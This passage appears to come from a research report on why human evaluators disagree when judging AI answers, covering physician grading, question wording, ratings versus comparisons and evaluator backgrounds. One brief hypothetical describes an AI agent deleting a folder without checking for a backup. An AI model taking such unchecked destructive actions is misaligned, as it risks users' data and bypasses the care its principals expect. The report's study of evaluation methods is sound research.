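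Agreement also depends heavily on which cases are selected. *Addressing benchmarking gaps in large language models for health and medicine* reports a kappa of 0.897 between two physicians who judged 197 items based on HealthBench, after five items with conflicting rubrics had been discarded.

### How much the physician and the criterion explain

Borgohain and Mariathas analysed 60,896 verdicts by 186 physicians on 29,511 cases. They coded "met" as 1 and "not met" as 0, then divided the variance of the verdicts into three parts:

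| Part | Variance | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Physician | 0.0043 | 2.4% |
| Criterion | 0.0286 | 15.8% |
| Residual | 0.1477 | 81.8% |

Differences between physicians account for little of the variation because few physicians were much stricter or more lenient than the rest. Differences between criteria account for more because answers meet some criteria far more often than others, and the residual is all the remaining variation.

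Borgohain and Mariathas treat the residual as pattern noise and occasion noise, but it must also contain differences between cases, because their model has no term for the individual case. For example, even if two physicians agree that an answer warning about withdrawal meets the criterion and an answer without the warning fails it, the difference between the answers still goes into the residual.

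The split rate gives a rough breakdown of the residual variance. When two physicians judge each case, half the split rate estimates the variance within cases, which here is 0.225 / 2 ≈ 0.11, or about 62% of the total variance. Subtracting the 2.4% due to the physician leaves about 60% for disagreement tied to particular cases. The remaining 22 points or so of the residual come from differences between answers that physicians agree about.

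Even so, disagreement tied to particular cases is much larger than differences in overall strictness. Borgohain and Mariathas identified seven physicians with unusual grading patterns, and removing their votes lowered the split rate by only 0.06 percentage points. The criterion accounted for only 3.6–6.9% of the variance in whether physicians disagreed, depending on the method. Split rates varied somewhat between medical specialties, but no two specialties differed reliably. Physicians didn't agree more within their apparent specialty either, though this is a weak test because the researchers had to guess each physician's specialty from the cases they had graded.

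No physician judged the same case twice, so we can't tell from the data how much of the disagreement would remain if they judged the cases again. Borgohain and Mariathas cite a study in which pathologists looked again at biopsies with borderline abnormalities and repeated their first diagnosis only 53% of the time. If physicians grading AI answers are similarly inconsistent, a good part of their disagreement is occasion noise, which is variation in one person's judgments of the same case at different times.

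### Middling answers

Borgohain and Mariathas report that physicians agree on clearly good and bad answers and split on those in between. They measured an answer's quality by the share of "met" verdicts it received. Disagreement was 38.5% for answers with a share below 50% and 1.9% for those above 94%. In the curve they fitted, disagreement rises and then falls as quality increases.

A curve of this shape would appear even if physicians had no particular difficulty with middling answers. Suppose each physician independently marks a case as met with probability p. The chance that two of them split is then:

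chance of a split = 2p(1 − p)

This is 50% when p is 0.5, 18% when p is 0.9, and zero when p is 0 or 1. The method also uses the same verdicts twice, so if one physician says "met" and the other says "not met", the case both pulls the answer's quality score towards the middle and counts as a disagreement.

To reduce the second problem, Borgohain and Mariathas recalculated each quality score without the case in question. The variance explained fell from 8.3% to 3.0%. Some relationship remains, so answers of middling quality are a reasonable place to look for hard cases, but only slightly better than a random sample.

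### Missing information and medical uncertainty

The most useful result concerns two kinds of uncertainty. In a separate exercise, physicians had reached a consensus on whether each conversation involved reducible uncertainty, such as missing context or ambiguous phrasing, or only irreducible uncertainty, where medicine itself has no clear answer. Borgohain and Mariathas compared split rates across 8,526 cases with these labels:

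| Uncertainty in the conversation | Cases | Physicians split | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2,730 | 13.2% | (baseline) |
| Irreducible only | 2,376 | 13.4% | 1.01 |
| Some reducible | 3,420 | 28.0% | 2.55 |

Missing context or ambiguous phrasing multiplies the odds of a split (the share of cases that split divided by the share that don't) by 2.55 and roughly doubles the split rate. Real medical uncertainty makes no visible difference, although the confidence interval for its odds ratio, 0.82 to 1.25, is consistent with a modest effect in either direction.

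This is surprising, since you would expect doctors to disagree most where medicine is uncertain. Perhaps they can still agree on how an answer should handle an open question, for instance by admitting that the evidence is mixed. Doctors did disagree least on criteria about hedging, at 19.2%, and most on criteria about seeking context, at 30.0%.

Those two rates also weaken the result, because conversations with missing context may attract more criteria about seeking context, which physicians find harder to judge. The 2.55 is exactly what the raw percentages give, so the analysis doesn't adjust for the criterion being judged. No one supplied the missing details and asked the physicians again, either. Chen and Zhang's experiment with word pairs and online comments is better evidence that added context can reduce disagreement, since it helped on the most ambiguous items.

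Missing information doesn't account for most disagreement either. Physicians agreed on 72% of the cases with reducible uncertainty and split on 13% of those with none. The uncertainty labels explain about 3.4% of the variance in disagreement, similar to the 3.0% for answer quality. Evaluative wording in the criteria, such as a requirement that a reply be "appropriate", explains at most about 1%. Most of the reason two physicians split on a particular case remains unexplained.

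### Ten causes of disagreement in chat data

In general chat data, where most requests aren't medical, other causes come to the fore. Zhang and colleagues read pairs from MultiPref and HelpSteer2 on which evaluators had preferred different answers, and sorted the apparent causes into ten types in four classes:

| Class | Cause | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | The request has several valid readings | 20% | 22% |
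| Style | Length and detail | 38% | 44% |
| Style | Format | 20% | 32% |
| Style | Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| Style | Technical level | 10% | 10% |
| Refusals | Safety concerns | 16% | 0% |
| Refusals | Limits of the model's abilities | 4% | 4% |
| Refusals | Complying or refusing | 5% | 4% |
| Refusals | Two different ways of refusing | 20% | 0% |
| Errors | Mistakes or broken text in an answer | 14% | 24% |

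The columns add up to more than 160% because disagreement over a pair can have several causes. A typical split over the task came from a prompt for the model to pretend to be a PostgreSQL database server. One response introduced itself as a server, and the other displayed a command prompt and waited. Both are sensible readings of the request. A split over safety came from a question about acceptable ways to discipline a pet physically. One response rejected the question, and the other answered it.

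The mix of causes depends on where the prompts come from. MultiPref includes prompts from Anthropic's data on harmful requests. HelpSteer2 draws mostly on conversations that ChatGPT users chose to share, and its sample contained no splits over safety. A team working on medication or self-harm will probably see far more disagreement about refusals than either column shows.

Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreements come from unclear tasks and individual taste, and that evaluator error plays a smaller part. The table supports the first claim better than the second. The researchers looked for plausible reasons for the disagreements afterwards, without asking the evaluators or retesting them. If one answer was much longer than the other, they could attribute the split to length even if an evaluator had misread the prompt. The "errors" class covers faults in the AI's answers, which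 evaluators may have missed or weighed differently, so it doesn't measure how often evaluators were careless.

Sorting the splits by cause was also hard. Three of the researchers independently assigned causes to 50 new pairs from each dataset, and their kappas for choosing exactly the same set of causes were 0.59 and 0.58, so the percentages are rough. Still, length is the most common cause in both datasets by a clear margin, and about a fifth of the splits in each involve an unclear request.

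A team with little time should start with the pairs where evaluators had strong preferences in opposite directions. Zhang and colleagues found that these made up 11% of all pairs in MultiPref and 15% in HelpSteer2, compared with 39% and 24% for all pairs that met their definition of disagreement.

### Predicting which cases will split

Predicting which cases will split evaluators would save money. Researchers often measure how good such predictions are by AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen case that split evaluators gets a higher score than a randomly chosen case they agreed on. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1.

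On HealthBench, Borgohain and Mariathas scored 0.58 at best when predicting which cases physicians would split on. They used the length of the answer, the wording of the criterion and the number of physicians who judged the case. Including the number of physicians slightly inflates the score, because a case with more judges has more chances to split, whatever its content. Predictions from the full text of the conversation, answer and criterion scored 0.48–0.49, no better than guessing.

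By contrast, Raghu and colleagues reached 0.78 when predicting disagreement between specialists grading eye scans for diabetic damage. Scan grading is a narrow task with a standard scale, and a blurred or ambiguous image may be easier to recognise than an ambiguous piece of advice.

An AUC of 0.78 is much more useful in practice than one of 0.58. Suppose evaluators would split on 22.5% of cases, and a team sends the highest-scoring fifth of all cases to extra evaluators. If the scores of split and agreed cases both follow bell curves of equal width, about 30% of the selected cases will split at an AUC of 0.58, compared with about 53% at 0.78.

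Zhang and colleagues trained reward models to predict a spread of opinions. On general chat data, these models scored 0.615 on MultiPref and 0.648 on HelpSteer2, while ordinary reward models scored below 0.5. *Quantifying and Predicting Disagreement in Graded Human Ratings* (2026) reports a moderate correlation between predicted and actual variation in ratings, and recommends assigning more evaluators to items that are likely to divide people. But its models often underestimated disagreement on items where evaluators took opposing sides, which are the items a team most needs to find.

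*Tracing How Annotators Think* (2025) recorded how evaluators read as they compared answers. Re-reading was associated with agreement, and longer paths that looped back through the text were associated with disagreement. A team could use such signs to decide which cases need another evaluator, but not to choose cases before judging begins.

### A procedure for finding and sorting splits

Hard cases are difficult to predict, so the dependable way to find them is to have several people judge each candidate. A team can still make its sample more likely to include them by over-sampling requests that lack important details, answers of middling quality, and pairs in which one answer complies and the other refuses. It can also write variants of a case that fall on different sides of the borderline, such as the same medication question from an adult and from a fifteen-year-old.

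The sample should include some randomly chosen cases too, because the team's own idea of a borderline case may be wrong. The team also needs to record how it chose each case, so it can estimate how often evaluators would split in real use. Suppose half the sample is borderline cases, where evaluators split on 40%, and half is other cases, where they split on 10%. They would split on 25% of the sample, but on only 13% of real requests if a tenth of those are borderline.

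Two evaluators per case are enough for a first pass but will miss many splits. When the wider pool is evenly divided, two people still agree half the time, while five are unanimous only 6% of the time. When the pool divides 80 to 20, five people are unanimous in about a third of cases. It makes sense to add evaluators wherever the first two disagree, and also to a random share of the cases where they agree, to estimate how many splits the first pass missed.

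Drawing all the evaluators from one group can also hide splits. Two crowdworkers and two experts judged each pair of responses in MultiPref. *Whose Gold?* (2026) examined the 2,885 pairs on which both groups were internally unanimous and found that the groups contradicted each other on 9.2% of them. Those pairs would have looked like clear cases if only one group had judged them.

Evaluators should write down a reason before they see anyone else's verdict. For HelpSteer3-Preference, Nvidia asked evaluators for a reason of one or two sentences. OpenAI's summarisation project went further and had evaluators write how they understood each summary before they saw the original post. This brought out ambiguities they might have missed after reading the post. The same method would work with a user's request if evaluators described the person they imagine before reading the answers.

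Written reasons are useful clues, but people don't always know or admit what swayed them. In *HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024), a language model found stylistic factors such as politeness in only 5.9% of the reasons given by evaluators, whose guidelines told them to concentrate on substance. Zhang and colleagues attributed about a third of the disagreements in HelpSteer2 partly to format. The two figures come from different sets of judgments and somewhat different ideas of style, but they are far enough apart to suggest that stated reasons need testing.

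The test is to change one thing and ask again:

| Change | Likely cause if the split shrinks | What to do next |
|---|---|---|
| Supply a missing detail | Missing information | Include the detail if the model will have it; otherwise add an answer that asks for it |
| Name the quality to judge | Vague instruction | Rewrite the instruction |
| Provide a source and more time | A factual question that is hard to answer | Find evaluators who know the subject |

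New evaluators should judge the changed version while a comparison group judges the original. If the same people judge both, some will change their minds just because they looked again. Changing the instructions can affect agreement considerably. In *Safe RLHF* (2023), evaluators agreed 69.0% of the time on which answer was more helpful and 66.5% on which was safer, but only 61.7% when giving one overall verdict.

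Evaluators can also discuss the cases they split on. OpenAI's researchers agreed about 95% of the time on summaries they had discussed, compared with 80% on the easiest pairs. Discussion can reveal a fact that one person overlooked, but people also defer to confident colleagues, so the team should keep the verdicts from before the discussion.

Some disagreement will survive all of this, and the team then needs to know whether it is lasting or random. *What Does Disagreement Mean?* (2026) derives a simple way to find out by asking the same people again. For a choice between two answers:

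lasting disagreement = rate at which different people disagree − rate at which one person disagrees with themselves

If everyone answered by tossing a coin, both rates would be 50% and the difference would be zero. All of the disagreement would be lasting if everyone held a fixed view, because nobody would contradict themselves. For the controversial pairs in the kidney study described earlier, the formula gives 20–30 percentage points of lasting disagreement. The formula assumes that people answer afresh each time, so someone who remembers and repeats their first answer will make the disagreement look more lasting than it is.

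This work is best done before most of the data arrives. Lambert describes a typical data supplier contract as lasting about six weeks, with weekly deliveries and the first weeks set aside for calibration. Problems with the instructions are much easier to fix then than after evaluators have judged thousands of cases.

### Sorting the antidepressant case

Suppose twenty evaluators judge the antidepressant question from the start of this report. Twelve prefer answer B, which explains the risks of stopping suddenly, and eight prefer answer A, which mostly refers the user to their prescriber. Of the 190 possible pairs of evaluators, 96 (51%) disagree. Two weeks later the same people judge the case again, and three of them (15%) switch. Subtracting that from 51% leaves 36 points of lasting disagreement, so asking more people the same question would measure the split more precisely but not remove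 it.

The eight who chose A gave different reasons. Three pictured someone who had taken the drug for years and needed a doctor's supervision. Two took "better" to mean "safer" and thought the less detailed answer was safer. One thought B exaggerated the danger of withdrawal. The other two said an assistant should never make it easier to bypass a doctor.

To test the first reason, the team shows the case to three new groups of twenty. One group reads that the user has taken paroxetine for ten years, another reads that the user is three weeks into a low dose, and the third reads the original case. Suppose 18 people in the first group choose B, 13 in the second and 12 in the third. The history seems to matter, though perhaps in the opposite direction from what the three evaluators expected, since nearly everyone wants the warning when stopping suddenly is most dangerous. But with groups this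 small, a gap as wide as 18 against 12 would turn up by chance about one time in fifteen, so the team should try the same change on other medication questions before relying on the result.

The real model won't have that history, so the team shouldn't record the 18–2 verdict as the answer to the original question. The compromise reply suggested earlier gives a short warning and asks about the drug. The team can add it as answer C and have new evaluators compare it with A and B.

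The two people who read "better" as "safer" need a clearer question. If the team asks separately which answer is safer and which is more useful, those two may still choose A as safer, but everyone will at least be judging the same thing. The person who thought B exaggerated the danger has raised a factual point. The advice not to stop suddenly is well established, so a patient leaflet may settle whether B should include a warning. It won't settle how common withdrawal symptoms are, which specialists still dispute. If B gives a percentage, someone who knows the research should check it.

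The two evaluators who object to bypassing a doctor may not change their minds whatever the team shows them. Answer C might satisfy them if it urges the user to speak to the prescriber first. If they still prefer A, the team should keep their verdicts and reasons with the case and mark it as a disagreement about values, so that anyone who later bases a rule on the case can see what the rule will override.

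## Wording the question and choosing the form of the answer

In the antidepressant example, two of the twenty evaluators read "better" as "safer". A clearer question would have prevented that, but evaluators can still reach different verdicts on the same answer depending on which clear question they are asked and whether they reply with a rating or a choice.

### Asking about a feature or about a rule

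A team that wants to know whether AI answers break a rule can ask evaluators directly. It can instead ask them only whether each answer has the features the rule forbids, and have a program apply the rule. The second method looks more objective, and logically the two should give the same result.

In practice, asking people whether something has the features a rule bans gives different results from asking them whether it breaks the rule. In *Judging facts, judging norms*, Balagopalan, Madras and colleagues (2023) wrote four simple rules, for clothing at work or school, school meals, dogs in apartment buildings and online comments. Each rule banned three features, such as high sugar content in a meal. For each rule, the researchers took 2,000 photos or comments from existing datasets. Twenty people per item said whether each feature was present, without seeing the rule, and the researchers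 counted a violation whenever someone reported at least one feature. Twenty others read the rule, said whether the item broke it, and then picked the features that justified their verdict.

The factual questions led to more findings of violation under all four codes. The average gap was below 8 percentage points for clothing and comments, and between 15 and 20 points for meals and dogs. The gap was often wider on contentious items. For meals, verdicts differed significantly between the two methods on 38% of all items, but on 63% of those where at least a fifth of the factual verdicts disagreed with the majority.

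Some of this gap could come from errors adding up across features. If someone wrongly reports each of three features 5% of the time, and any one of them counts as a violation, the result is a false violation 14% of the time. But people who had seen the rule were also less likely to report 11 of the 12 individual features, so accumulated errors can't explain the whole gap. Telling the factual group about the setting, for example that the clothes were for an office or school, didn't close the gap. Asking people who had seen the rule about compliance instead of violation didn't significantly change their verdicts.

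Balagopalan and colleagues suggest that people give the benefit of the doubt when a verdict could harm someone. The wearer of a skirt may get into trouble if someone wrongly judges that it breaks a rule, but not if someone merely misdescribes it as short. Nobody gets into trouble when an evaluator rejects a chatbot's answer, so the gap between the two kinds of judgment may be smaller for AI outputs.

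The difference carried over into trained models. Models trained on the factual labels predicted people's verdicts on the rule less accurately and found too many violations. The loss of accuracy was similar to that from adding 20–40% noise to the labels or removing 50–95% of the data. This comparison treats the direct verdicts as correct, which makes sense if the aim is to reproduce human judgment. A team that wants a rule applied strictly might prefer the factual labels. A team that scores answers by checking features one at a time, as many rubrics require, should at least compare its scores with direct verdicts on some of the same answers.

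### Personal views or a shared standard

Instructions can invite evaluators to give their own opinion or tell them to apply a standard that someone else has written. Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021), in *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*, call the first approach descriptive and the second prescriptive. They randomly assigned 60 people to three groups, which all judged the same 200 Twitter posts:

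| Question | Guidance | Agreement | Fleiss' kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Do you personally feel this post is hateful?" | None | 73.9% | 0.20 |
| "Does this post meet the criteria for hate speech?" | Short definition | 72.5% | 0.15 |
| "Does this post meet the criteria for hate speech?" | Detailed guidelines | 93.7% | 0.78 |

The kappas imply that chance alone would have produced about 67% agreement in the first two groups, so 73.9% is a weak result. Asking about "criteria" made no visible difference when people had only a short definition. They seem to have relied on their own views, and they tended to disagree about the same posts as the first group. The detailed guidelines raised agreement to 93.7%, which shows that people could apply them consistently, but not that they define hate speech well.

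Descriptive instructions suit a team that wants to know what people think and which cases divide them. The team needs many evaluators, since a handful of people can't represent a population. In one project that Röttger and colleagues cite, 641 people judged toxicity, but in only 15 posts. It's also hard to tell an unusual opinion from a mistake, and reducing the answers to a majority verdict discards the differences the team wanted to collect.

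Prescriptive instructions suit a team that wants a model to apply one policy consistently. Disagreement then points to an evaluator's mistake or a gap in the guidelines, either of which needs fixing. Outsiders can also read the guidelines and object to them. But somebody has to decide the policy, and writing it down takes a lot of work. Guidelines for Facebook's moderators that leaked in 2021 ran to 300 pages. Even long guidelines leave gaps, which evaluators fill with their own views.

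Röttger and colleagues' main complaint is that most datasets neither clearly ask evaluators for their own opinions nor clearly require them to apply set rules. If a team asks "Which answer is better?" and adds a page of general principles, the verdicts reflect both the principles and the evaluators' opinions, and nobody can separate the two afterwards.

### Changing only the question

Wording can matter more when evaluators judge a series of actions, because "better" may then refer to the results or the decisions behind them. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues, 2025) studied this with a simple driving game. Players lose one point for each move, gain one for each coin, and gain 50 for reaching the destination. People learned the scoring and then compared pairs of short paths.

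An RLHF algorithm depends on an assumption about how people make such comparisons. Under the partial-return model, people prefer the path that earns more points while they are watching. Under the regret model, they prefer the path that comes closer to the best possible play, counting the points the vehicle could still earn afterwards.

Suppose the destination is six moves away, so the best possible total is 50 − 6 = 44. Path 1 goes three moves in the wrong direction and picks up a coin. Path 2 goes three moves towards the destination.

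| | Path 1 | Path 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Points during the path (partial return) | −2 | −3 |
| Best total still possible | 39 | 44 |
| Regret (44 minus the best total still possible) | 5 | 0 |

The partial-return model predicts a preference for path 1, and the regret model predicts path 2. In both models the preference is probabilistic:

probability of preferring path 1 = 1 / (1 + e^(−d))

Here d is path 1's advantage in points. Under partial return, d is 1 and the probability of choosing path 1 is 73%. Under regret, d is −5 and the probability is less than 1%. A wrong assumption can badly distort what the algorithm learns. If people choose path 2 because it is the better decision, but the algorithm assumes partial return, the coin is the only difference it can take into account, so it will learn that people dislike coins.

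Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tried to bring people's answers closer to either the partial return model or the regret model by changing only the question. A control group saw "Which path do you prefer?" A second group saw "Which path has better immediate outcomes?", which should favour partial return. A third saw "Which path reflects better decision-making?", which should favour regret. The second question had a small but statistically significant effect in the intended direction, while the third had a smaller effect that could have been due to chance.

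This is weak evidence because each group had only nine people. The significance tests also compared individual answers instead of people, so a few people's habits could be counted many times. In a follow-up with random events in the game and ten people per group, a question designed to encourage a third model significantly shifted answers towards regret instead. A team therefore can't assume that a new wording will have the intended effect.

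Training had a stronger effect. The researchers taught other groups of ten people to calculate either partial return or regret and let them practise with feedback. Both groups' answers moved clearly towards the model they had learned. When other people had the same training and then judged paths in a different game, the effect persisted for partial return but disappeared for regret, perhaps because calculating regret had tired them. Training didn't always improve what the algorithm learned. In the original game, partial-return training produced worse results than no training, whereas both reworded questions led to near-optimal play more often than the control question. Rewording is also much cheaper than training, so it makes sense to try it first.

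The distinction between a good outcome and a good decision matters for AI agents that carry out long tasks, though hardly for a single chatbot answer. If an agent deletes a folder without checking for a backup and happens to lose nothing important, evaluators may judge the outcome good but the decision bad. The team needs to ask evaluators about whichever of the two it wants to train.

Ghafouri and colleagues ran a small survey to see whether wording affects how people rate AI prompts. Participants rated prompts that differed only slightly in wording, and about 13% of them gave inconsistent scores to prompts with the same meaning. The survey wasn't a controlled experiment, so it can't separate the effect of wording from the changes people make when they rate the same thing twice. The result justifies little beyond testing wording on a larger group.

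### Ratings or comparisons

Evaluators can rate each answer separately or choose between two. In *Peering Through Preferences*, Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023) collected both kinds of judgment on the same AI answers and reported that the ratings and comparisons disagreed about 60% of the time. People rated each answer from 1 to 7, and in the comparisons they could choose either answer or call the two equal. The researchers converted the ratings into preferences, so an answer rated 5 beat an answer rated 4.

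The 60% figure overstates the problem. Ratings and comparisons favoured opposite answers in only 14% of 500 pairs. In another 45%, one method produced a tie and the other a winner. When both produced a winner, the winners differed about a third of the time.

Ordinary disagreement between people could explain much of this. Bansal and colleagues found 62.7% agreement between one person's comparisons and the majority of three others, with half credit when only one side called a tie. Agreement between ratings and comparisons, scored the same way, was 63.1%. Switching from one method to the other may therefore add little further disagreement.

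The choice between ratings and comparisons still affected the trained models. Bansal and colleagues trained one reward model on ratings and another on comparisons, both from GPT-3.5-Turbo, and used each to select the best of 64 answers. When people compared the selected answers with those of a reference model, the win rate was 39.2% for the model trained on ratings and 45.1% for the model trained on comparisons, against 33.9% with no selection. When people rated the answers instead, the gains were 5 points for the model trained on ratings and 4.3 points for the model trained on comparisons.

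In a study by Bansal and colleagues, a model trained on comparisons did clearly better than one trained on ratings when people compared answers, but the two were almost level when people rated them. This only partly supports the study's conclusion that each method of evaluation favours models trained with the same method. A team that trains and tests with the same form of question may still overestimate its progress, so it should test with the other form as well.

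### One dataset judged in several ways

Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025), in *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*, studied whether disagreement comes mainly from the cases, the evaluators or the form of the task. They took 720 pairs of answers from an Anthropic dataset, half about helpfulness and half about harmlessness. Thirty-three students rated the answers from 1 to 5 and, at a different time, compared the same pairs. Two students judged each pair. Language models also labelled the data.

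Agreement on which answer was better was about the same with ratings (weighted kappa 0.38) as with comparisons (0.40), although developers often assume that comparisons are more reliable. The labels themselves differed more between the two forms, with the same student giving the same verdict in both only 60% of the time, counting ties.

The hard cases also differed between the two forms. Students disagreed strongly about roughly 10% of the ratings and 13% of the comparisons. The overlap between these two sets of cases was 0.25, where 1 would mean the sets were identical. The overlap between the cases that divided students and those that divided language models was below 0.07, though the models were small, with 8 billion parameters or fewer. Dsouza and Kovatchev conclude that few cases are ambiguous under every design, and that difficulty depends more on the design than on the case.

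The data don't fully support that conclusion. With only two people judging each case, chance strongly affects which cases appear divisive. An overlap of 0.25 is low, but unrelated sets of these sizes would still overlap by a little more than 0.1. Nobody repeated the task in the same form, so the study can't show how much of the change came from the form and how much from people changing their minds. In the three-day repeat test described earlier, people chose the same answer 68% of the time even though the form stayed the same. That test used different people and material, but it suggests that occasion noise could account for much of the change here.

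Either way, if two people disagree when rating a case, that is only weak evidence that another two will disagree when they compare answers. A team that plans to train on comparisons should therefore use comparisons to find its hard cases.

Ratings are still useful because a comparison can't show that both answers are unacceptable. A team can have evaluators choose between two answers and then say whether the one they chose is good enough to send to the user.

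### Scale length, ties and doubt

None of these studies varied only the number of points on a scale, so they can't show how many points work best. But they do show that a scale can fail to separate answers. In Bansal and colleagues' data, about 80% of answers scored above the midpoint of the seven-point scale, and many got the top score. Ratings produced ties on 41% of pairs, compared with 31% for direct comparisons.

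A longer scale would break some of those ties, but that helps only if people can make such fine distinctions consistently. If an evaluator's second rating of an answer typically differs from the first by 15 points, a 100-point scale has hardly any more usable steps than a seven-point one. A team can measure this consistency by having people rate a few dozen answers twice before it chooses a scale.

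Some teams don't allow ties because they want a winner to train on. An evaluator who sees no difference then has to pick one anyway, and the record looks like any other preference. Other teams allow ties and then discard them. Bansal and colleagues did this because their training method couldn't learn from ties, but other methods can. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues describe one that records a tie as half a vote for each option. If P is the model's predicted probability that people prefer the first option, the training loss for a tie is:

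loss = −½ log P − ½ log(1 − P)

The loss is lowest when P is 0.5, so the model learns to score the two options equally. This may be what a team wants when the two answers are equally good.

An evaluator who calls two answers equal has judged them, while one who chooses "can't tell" may lack the knowledge or the details to do so. Ghafouri and colleagues cite survey research in which a "don't know" option changed the pattern of answers dramatically, because people without an opinion often give one to be cooperative. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues offered "can't tell" but left those answers out of their analysis. Such answers are among the most useful a team studying hard cases can get, especially if evaluators also indicate whether they need more information about the user or more knowledge of the subject. Some people will choose "can't tell" to avoid effort, so if someone often chooses it on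 clear cases, the team should find out why.

Evaluators need a separate question about confidence, because "B is slightly better" could mean that they are certain of a small difference or unsure about a large one. *Confidence-weighted integration of human and machine judgments for superior decision-making* (2024) describes a way to weight judgments by confidence when combining them. Adding a human improved the performance of a team of machines, even on BrainBench, a neuroscience test on which language models do much better than human experts. But BrainBench has correct answers, so researchers can check how well a person's confidence predicts their accuracy. In a dispute about values, without such a check, weighting by confidence would give the most certain people more influence without evidence that their judgments are better.

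Evaluators can also record why they reached a verdict. *Let Guidelines Guide You* (2024) points out that most projects with written guidelines never record which guideline an evaluator relied on, and proposes storing it with each label. Two evaluators who reject the same answer may be relying on different guidelines. If several evaluators can't find a guideline that fits, the people who maintain the guidelines know where the gap is.

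### Order, suggestions and labels

The order of questions can affect verdicts. Balagopalan and colleagues cite a classic study by Simon and Mahan, in which jurors were less likely to find a defendant guilty if they first estimated the probability that the defendant had committed the act. In their own experiment, Balagopalan and colleagues found no significant difference between asking for the verdict before and after people picked out features. But a school meal takes seconds to judge and a criminal trial involves far more evidence, so a team with complicated cases should try both orders.

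The order of the answers can matter too. Dsouza and Kovatchev's students preferred the first answer 43% of the time and the second 37%. This gap may not be a bias towards whatever comes first, because students also rated the first answers slightly higher when judging them individually, so those answers were probably better. Most projects don't have separate ratings to check against, so they should swap the sides at random and show some pairs to the same evaluator again in reverse.

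A suggested verdict can have a larger effect, and it may matter who appears to have made it. In *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) asked 1,339 Greek teachers to grade a student's exercise after seeing a suggested grade of 5 out of 10 and which of the five parts were correct. For some teachers, four parts were correct, so the fair grade was 8 and the suggestion was too harsh. For the rest, only one part was correct, so the fair grade was 2 and the suggestion was too lenient. The researchers randomly attributed the suggestion to either a colleague or an AI grading system.

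| Suggested grade | Distance from fair grade, "colleague" | Distance from fair grade, "AI" |
|---|---|---|
| Too harsh | 1.38 points | 1.58 points |
| Too lenient | 1.93 points | 1.81 points |

Teachers corrected the harsh grade less when they thought it came from an AI. Goulas and colleagues report a gap 22% larger under the AI label after adjusting for differences between the teachers; the raw averages differ by 14%. The label made no significant difference when the grade was too lenient, and a further test confirmed that its effect depended on the direction of the error. Teachers who left the harsh grade alone tended to rate the AI as more competent, but they gave those ratings after grading, so they may have been justifying a decision they had already made.

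The suggestion itself probably mattered more than its label. A teacher who left the suggested grade unchanged would be three points from the fair grade. Teachers' grades were 1.4 to 1.9 points away on average, although they could have worked out the fair grade by counting the correct parts. No group graded the exercise without a suggestion, so the size of the suggestion's effect is unknown.

Evaluators who check an AI grader's verdicts are in a similar position, but they usually have no list of correct parts to help them. They should give their own verdict before they see the grader's. If they have to review an existing verdict, it's better not to tell them whether a person or an AI produced it.

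### Three versions of the antidepressant question

A team worried that the withdrawal warning in answer B might help people bypass their doctor could ask about B in three ways:

| Question | What it measures |
|---|---|
| Does this answer contain information that someone could use when stopping the drug without a doctor? | Whether evaluators see a particular feature in the answer |
| Our rule is that the assistant must not help users stop a prescribed drug without medical supervision. Does this answer break the rule? | How evaluators apply the team's rule |
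| Would you personally want an assistant to give this answer to this user? | What evaluators themselves think is acceptable |

Suppose 15 of 20 evaluators say yes to the first question, because a warning about withdrawal is useful to anyone who stops. Only 9 say yes to the second, because B also tells the user to contact the prescriber. Twelve say yes to the third. The team would have recorded a violation by 15 votes to 5 if it had asked only the first question and let a program apply the rule. Evaluators who considered the rule directly would have cleared B by 11 to 9. Training on the 15-to-5 result would teach the model to leave out the warning.

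The second question is right if the team has settled on its rule and wants to know whether people can apply it. A 9–11 split suggests they can't yet, because "help" could mean encouraging someone to stop or merely telling them something useful. The third question makes sense if the team is still deciding what the rule should be, but it needs answers from many more than 20 people.

### Does the wording create the preference?

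Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues deliberately steered people's answers towards the assumptions of the algorithm that would learn from them. One objection is that this creates the preference the team wanted to measure. If a team picks a question because the answers fit its algorithm, the good fit is no evidence that the algorithm models what people want correctly. The risk is greater with questions about values. A team could ask which answer "avoids enabling unsafe changes to medication", get a majority for A and present it as what the public wants.

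The usual reply is that no wording is neutral. When people were asked "Which path do you prefer?", their answers fitted the regret model better than the partial-return model, so they had supplied their own interpretation of a question that sounds neutral. Ghafouri and colleagues point to older research in which people chose one option but scored the other higher, or chose differently when "90% survival" was reworded as "10% mortality". If people form a preference only when someone asks, every question helps shape it. Knowing what the answers are for can also change them. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues cite studies in which people overrode their own judgment because they believed their answers would train an AI system.

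The reply is convincing for the driving game because the researchers had taught everyone the scoring. They knew what people were trying to achieve and could check whether a new question helped the algorithm learn it. No such check exists for the antidepressant question. Every wording of it has some influence, but that doesn't make them all equally acceptable. Asking evaluators which answer is safer specifies what to judge and leaves them free to choose either one, whereas describing B as "enabling" supplies the conclusion.

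A team can measure how much its verdicts depend on wording by giving two reasonable versions of a question to randomly assigned groups. This takes more people than most projects assign to a case. If 60% of people choose an answer under one wording and 40% choose it under the other, the team needs about 95 people per wording for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. It could do this for a few important cases, or spread the two wordings across many cases and look for an overall shift. If the majority changes with the wording, the team should keep both results and not treat either as the settled verdict.

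The team should publish the exact wording of its question with the data, as Balagopalan and colleagues recommend. Otherwise, later users of the dataset could mistake verdicts that apply the team's rule for evidence that people agree with the rule.

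## Choosing evaluators: what their background changes

After settling on a question, a team has to decide who should answer it. Someone who once stopped an antidepressant abruptly may judge the withdrawal warning in answer B differently from someone who has never taken one. Several research groups have collected judgments from people with varied backgrounds to find out how much such differences matter.

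### Datasets for comparing evaluators

Comparing groups of evaluators takes many more than the usual three to five people per case. For *DICES Dataset*, Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023) had 123 Americans judge the same 350 conversations, in which people had tried to provoke a chatbot into an unsafe reply. They aimed for equal numbers in 12 groups defined by age and ethnicity. Each person answered 16 questions about harm, bias, misinformation, politics and company policy, and a single "yes" meant that person had judged the conversation unsafe. They removed 19 people for poor work, leaving 104. A second set has 60–70 judgments on each of 990 conversations, from people in India and the United States.

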